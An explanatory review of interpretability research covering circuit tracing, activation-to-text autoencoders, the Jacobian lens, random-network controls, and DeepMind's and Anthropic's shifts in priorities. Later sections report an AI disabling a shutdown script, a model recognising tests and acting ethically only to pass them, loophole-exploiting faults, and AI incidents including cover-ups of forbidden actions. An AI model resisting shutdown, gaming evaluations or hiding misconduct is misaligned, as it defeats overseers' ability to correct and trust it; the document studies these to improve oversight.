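Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers in which 30 million features replace the neurons. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they reproduce the output of the MLP layers. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They dropped the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph and the method circuit tracing.

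For the sum 36 + 59, the diagram has two paths that run side by side:

- On the rough path, features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The rough path doesn't have to be very accurate, since any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95.

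Like most people, the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying the 1. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, including carrying. Asking a model how it works therefore cannot replace examining its internal computation.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also held for the real one. When they suppressed the real model's features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", its answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the rough path were working. Suppressing the rough features for the two inputs weakened the rest of the rough path but did not affect the exact path.

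A more demanding test used text with no sum in it. The same "6 plus 9" features are active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, so the answer is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with the ones for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as their account of simple sums had predicted.

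But the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement's output also differs noticeably from the real layers' output, and the researchers make up the difference with error terms they can't interpret. They take the attention patterns from the real run as given, so the diagram doesn't explain why an attention head copied information from one token rather than another.

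Some of their tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers hold activations in the earlier layers at chosen values while they intervene, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Changes in the model's answers, such as the one from 1995 to 1998, are better evidence because the method does not guarantee them.

### Turning activations into text and back

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that explains activations in ordinary paragraphs (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It uses two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Anthropic explains that researchers cannot check a description directly,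 because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, but they can measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation),

so 0 means that the descriptions are no help and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

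A high score does not guarantee a true description, because the two copies might develop a private code that only looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A subtler problem is that the second copy is itself a language model, so it could recompute much of the activation from a good summary of the input text, even if the summary contained nothing about what the model was doing with that text. Tests that change the model's behaviour are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are active before the second line begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to a newer model,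 Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of its activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a note that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and worked better than a random change to the activations.

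The most convincing case came from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the new language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

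The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General claims were true more often than specific ones, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. The researchers could measure that rate only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They cannot check claims about what the model is computing in the same way, so they use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means.

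### Reading words from the middle layers

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, needs no second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also published by Anthropic in 2026, explains how it works. A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer causes small changes in its final state, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. Averaging the tables over 1,000 texts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. To read a residual stream h, the researchers calculate

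softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's own final multiplication, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the resulting token scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those that h tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many texts. They need not be the next word in this one.

When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

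They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated middle step, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Exchanging middle steps took effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging answers did, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has the answer. This addresses the worry that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8".

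In a harder test, the researchers checked whether a single exchange would work for many questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

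The lens can also show a word that has no effect on the task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations, and gave it several tasks.

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
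| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

"Spanish" appeared in the readings for all of these tasks, but the model evidently did not need it to write Spanish. Conversely, when the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readings. A concept's absence from the readings is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it. The directions that the lens reads account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and the basic version can show only single-token concepts.

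Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions had very noisy rates of change, which spoiled the average. Their improved version sorts activations into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. It finds middle steps more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. The lens may also suit some models better than others. Outside researchers found that the logit lens, an older method that leaves out J, did better on GPT-2 small at all 11 layers they compared.

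### A dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures so many spots that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for neural networks, in which researchers apply the same method to a network with random weights. That network has not been trained, so training cannot explain anything the method finds in it.

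In one demonstration, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. The researchers then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies).

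If none of the 100 random networks does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, p is about 0.1, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. No layer of the trained BERT passed this test, probably because a random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible".

Other findings survived the control. Probes can estimate a place's latitude and longitude from its name in Pythia-160m, a small model. Much of that information is already in the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, but the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than random ones. Comparing trained layers with random ones, rather than with guessing, shows how much training added.

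In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only in a version that represented a token with new random numbers each time it appeared.

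The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. Most of those features responded to one or a few tokens, and a description such as "fires on the word 'river'" can be true of a network that has learned nothing. A good average score is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, which did not happen in the random networks.

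Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version kept the features' directions fixed at random values. Another let the directions move during training, but only within about 37° of where they started. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, these restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones on every standard test.

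| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A limit of 37° still allows substantial learning, because random directions in such a model are nearly at right angles, and rotating one 37° towards a useful direction makes the two much more similar. An autoencoder with this limit is therefore a weaker control than a fully random one, but it still scores nearly the same on the tests as an autoencoder with no restriction.

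The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that mixed about 20 of 3,200 made-up features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the best found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

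### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Scores like these matter less if the features are useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published negative results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They tested whether classifiers built from autoencoder features would work better on kinds of request missing from the training examples.

An ordinary probe on the model's raw activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A classifier that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder must have lost some relevant information.

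This is good evidence against using autoencoders for tasks that people can define in advance and illustrate with examples. It is weaker evidence against using them to find things nobody thought to look for, because an ordinary probe needs labelled examples of its target.

### Better baselines and causal tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of the fixes proposed for these failures, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe may be, are statistical controls. This answers the view that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them, though the paper accepts that methods can improve. The controls also take little compute. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, and some controls require only shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at one layer.

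Another reply is that researchers should judge explanations by intervening on the model. A network with random weights would not answer "8" to the question about the spider, so it has no correct answer that swapping "spider" and "ant" could change. The natural control is a different change to the same trained model, such as the random change Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their experiment on rewards.

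The Jacobian lens has passed a stricter test of this kind. The researchers built a representation of each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from altering the readable part in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. These results are hard to explain unless the model uses the directions that the lens reads.

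However, a successful intervention shows only that a set of directions gives some control over the model, not that the model itself divides its activity into those units. Korznikov and colleagues found that restricted autoencoders were as good as fully trained ones at changing one fact without disturbing others.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Competing explanations of a network may pass the same causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes exclusive or and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

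Researchers ran every possible circuit in a tiny neural network as if it were the whole network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, which makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction: they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Exclusive or, for instance, can be computed as "at least one input is on, and not both" or as "only the first is on, or only the second is". They tried two such algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps, even under activation patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

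As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is on. Removing only one neuron doesn't change the output, so three circuits appear to explain the network: A alone, B alone, or both together.

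| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced on | Input 0, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network (A and B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Forcing each neuron on in turn shows that only the circuit with both neurons always matches the network. Preferring simple explanations would have given the wrong result, because it favours a circuit with one neuron and gives no reason to choose A over B.

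The example also suggests that the count of 45,500 is somewhat inflated. Many of the circuits must overlap, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. But activation patching is a fairly strict causal test, and it still left more than one candidate. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish between the rival explanations.

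Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers can do the same with explanations of the network. This doesn't work for removing a dangerous ability, because the ability remains if one mechanism is disabled and another can do the same job.

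### Whether two runs find the same features

A finding should also reappear when someone repeats the work. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

The language model was the same each time, so the other 70% can't be a complete list of its features. Those features might still be real. If the model has millions of features, each autoencoder may have found a different sample of them, just as two short dictionaries would include different rare words. Or the autoencoders may have divided the same activity in arbitrary ways. Either way, a researcher who fails to find a feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model has none.

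Findings about what a model does have sometimes been replicated more successfully than lists of features. One example is the finding that models can choose a rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it in Opus 4.6 with text descriptions. The Jacobian lens showed it in Sonnet 4.5, where replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light". Together, the three experiments are stronger evidence than any one of them because they used different methods and models. However, all three models are closed models from Anthropic, so outsiders cannot repeat the work on them. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

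### Whether separately trained networks converge

If separately trained networks developed similar internal structures, an explanation of one would be a useful guide to others. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020, on admittedly thin evidence, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because both kinds of data come from the same world.

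"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly tested whether language and vision models agree by using about a thousand captioned images. For each caption, the researchers found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They did the same for the images with a vision model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models tended to agree more with the vision model. The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the two models' lists still mostly differ.

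Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise as networks get larger, whether or not the networks have anything in common. Using the kind of control that the dead salmon study suggests, they shuffled the data to measure how much similarity appears by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare whole sets of representations, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, even between vision and language models.

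This supports the narrower claim that separately trained networks represent, to some extent, the same things as alike. That similarity may help researchers guess what features to look for in a new model, but it doesn't show that the networks use those features in the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks both arrange numbers in a circle, so the same numbers are neighbours in both, but they add them by different steps.

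## How much of a model must be understood, and by whom

Researchers can agree about what an experiment found and still disagree about whether anyone understands the network. When Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That may be enough for someone curious about how a language model adds, but it is far too little for someone who wants a guarantee that the model will never deceive its users.

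### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure is best read as an informed judgement, because the article gives no calculation for it and there is no agreed unit for measuring "inner workings".

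The two estimates are about different things. Cammarata's is about how many poles have a simple description, whether or not anyone has written it down. That figure could be 90% even if people had described almost none of the poles.

Even a complete set of correct labels can leave most of a computation unexplained. In the exclusive-or network, neuron A counts the inputs that are on, and neuron B is active only when both are on. These labels cover every hidden neuron, but the network's answer also depends on the weights from A and B to the output. The last three columns show the output for three different pairs of weights.

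| Inputs | A | B | Weights 1 and −2 | Weights 1 and −1 | Weights 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first network computes "exclusive or", the second computes "or" and the third computes "and". Someone with only the labels couldn't tell which network they were looking at.

Two weights are easy to read, but the number of connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. Two layers of 10,000 neurons each have 100 million possible connections between them. If a team labels 9,000 neurons in the first layer and works out what 9,000 of the connections do, it has explained 90% of that layer's neurons and 0.009% of the connections. Hilton may not have counted this way, and many connections are probably too weak to matter, but the example shows how both figures could be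 true of the same model.

Hilton's figure may also reflect ARC's unusually strict standard for explanations. The largest trained network whose explanation roughly meets that standard has 32 parameters, whereas 0.01% of a trillion-parameter model is 100 million parameters, so 0.01% would be a generous estimate by that standard.

### A scanner for AI models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027.

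A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works, so this standard is lower than full understanding. The essay is not entirely consistent, since it also describes a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model.

Part of Amodei's confidence came from the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. But he suspected that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

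An exercise at Anthropic is better evidence that a scanner is possible. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a fault to find, which an inspector of a new model would not.

Amodei argued that interpretability was in a race with advances in AI. He thought companies might have AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, probably years before a scanner for examining models' inner workings was ready. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked.

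### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on particular safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that the team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It lists several obstacles:

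- Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations with substantial errors, which show no sign of going away.
- When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the first part did.
- Models increasingly write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes the process to be explained much more complicated.
- Networks designed to be easy to interpret are still too expensive to build at the scale of the best models.

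The team also had a more positive reason, which was that models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating and partial understanding was proving useful. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model unexpectedly showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. It had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

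Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. The best one came from comparing just two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They knew very little about how the model recognises a test, and autoencoder features worked no better. The DeepMind team warns that in work like this it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test or is a side effect of tampering with the model.

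In another investigation, the researchers did not need to look inside the model, and an account of the circuits involved would have added little of practical use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by having to do two incompatible things. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

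The team wants researchers to measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and see whether people who don't know the goal can find it. The team also wants to judge attempts at full reverse engineering by whether they help with such tasks, not by how closely they reproduce activations.

Some researchers think this will discourage fundamental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods must compete with simpler methods that ignore a model's inner workings, the work that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replies that the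 vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

The hidden-goal task is a partial answer to the objection, because finding the goal requires learning something about the model. But a proxy task can measure only the kinds of understanding that someone has thought to test.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. Its writer, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team expressing a personal view, compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, in which a programmer prints a few values, reruns the program and guesses what went wrong. A programmer who uses a debugger can see the program's internal state as it runs, and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

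The writer also argues that future models will probably be very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works can tell when it is about to fail, which its past success alone would not show them. A commenter adds that if developers train a model to stop setting off a detector for bad behaviour, it may learn to hide the behaviour. If they understood what caused the behaviour, they could correct the cause instead.

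On this view, researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with values simulated from their explanations and see how much worse the model becomes. Tigges and colleagues later did something like this for the strong activations of single neurons. Researchers can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the writer can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and make them stricter as methods improve.

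The main sign of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, that is over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the MLP layers. The writer's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. It also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations over all the training text. Averaging over similar sentences is an easier test because it preserves whatever those sentences have in common.

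The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the group found the small circuits in models it had trained from scratch to have few connections. The writer guesses that the method could also explain existing models. Even in the new models, neurons chosen at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The writer accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

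One commenter on the post suggests that fully understanding a model is probably impossible, at least for a person, because the world is very detailed, a model takes in much of that detail, and no human could hold all of it. The commenter then considers an easier goal, which is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time to look things up. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which would again require understanding all the detail. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter sees no reason to call it ambitious.

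This is a good argument against certainty about large models. Nanda and colleagues could rule out hidden exceptions in their modular addition network by testing their explanation on every possible input, but nobody can test a language model on every possible text. The argument is less damaging to the last goal, because knowing the cause of a behaviour can make predictions much more reliable.

### Impossibility, urgency and cost

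Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of detail.

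One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simple method that explained Gemini's behaviour during shutdown would not work on a model that did not write down the relevant reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore wants to develop monitors that read activations.

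Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already caused incidents such as cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out.

These arguments are based on urgency and don't imply that full understanding is impossible. They fit Amodei's idea of a scanner quite well, since a scanner is supposed to diagnose faults. Lindsey's announcement departs from Amodei's forecast less than it may seem to, though it suggests that Anthropic no longer expects to achieve what he forecast mainly by explaining every part.

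The DeepMind team, too, particularly values work with quick results, because it takes seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years. It also argues that one more researcher will probably do more good on a practical problem than on full reverse engineering. That could be true even if reverse engineering would succeed after decades of work.

In its post, the DeepMind team writes that it "can't rule out" success with enough time and investment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sounded more pessimistic in an interview. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. His view is a judgement about existing methods and is much weaker than a proof that no method could work.

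Two leading teams have now moved away from the goal of full understanding, which is decent evidence that it is harder than they had hoped. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because both teams work for companies that need to explain faults in their models now.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The debate so far is about how much people can learn from studying a network. Whether they can acquire the knowledge encoded in it is a separate question. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested this with AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system.

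Kim borrowed an idea from education called the zone of proximal development, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Chess grandmasters tried to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts by solving puzzles based on board positions, without any explanation in words. They got better at the puzzles, though the article gives no figure for the improvement. Their comments suggested that they had consciously grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it was hard to tell how completely.

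The comments matter because a higher score alone could reflect practice, or a feel for good moves that the player cannot put into words. A grandmaster with only that feel could find the move but not explain why it is good, much like AlphaZero.

The method may not work outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a scientist who solved a problem by trained intuition would still have to justify the solution to colleagues. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the whole point of physics is to understand things from first principles.

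Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. This would help if a person could understand both the pieces and how they fit together, since the exclusive-or example shows that understanding each piece separately is not enough.

### Explanations too long for a person to read

Researchers already use AI systems to explain other AI systems. Anthropic used one to describe the features it found in its models, and Goodfire's agents described neurons. People could hardly write these descriptions by hand, and even reading them would take too long. If each of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet had a 20-word description, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 20 working years to read them all, and more than 650 to read a billion.

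A complete explanation of a large model might therefore exist only in a database that other models search and summarise. People already depend on knowledge that none of them holds alone. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part has someone who understands it and can answer the others' questions. With a machine-held explanation, there may be parts that no person has ever understood, and the system that answers the questions is another neural network that also needs explaining. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a particular person, and by that definition the model would still be opaque to everyone.

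For practical purposes, it may matter more whether people can check an explanation than whether they can hold all of it in mind. Tigges and colleagues could test the agents' descriptions without knowing how the agents had arrived at them, because a good description predicts what a neuron does. But people can check only a sample. If someone tested 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the descriptions were wrong. In a set of 30 million descriptions, that still allows up to 90,000 mistakes. If the system that wrote them were untrustworthy, the mistakes might well be concentrated in the features that matter most for safety.

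A network that only another network can explain is partly understood at best. People could use the explanation to predict and correct the model's behaviour, and would have good reason to trust it where they had tested it. This might satisfy an engineer, but not Krenn, who wants physicists themselves to understand, or the commenter who doubted that a person could fully understand a model. The commenter defined understanding as a person's ability to answer questions "without just delegating to some other system".

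Lindsey gives clear public communication about the causes of misaligned behaviour as one reason for Anthropic's new priorities, and Amodei wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. But outsiders can't inspect the activations of a closed model, so when its developer explains why the model misbehaved, the public has to take most of the explanation on trust.
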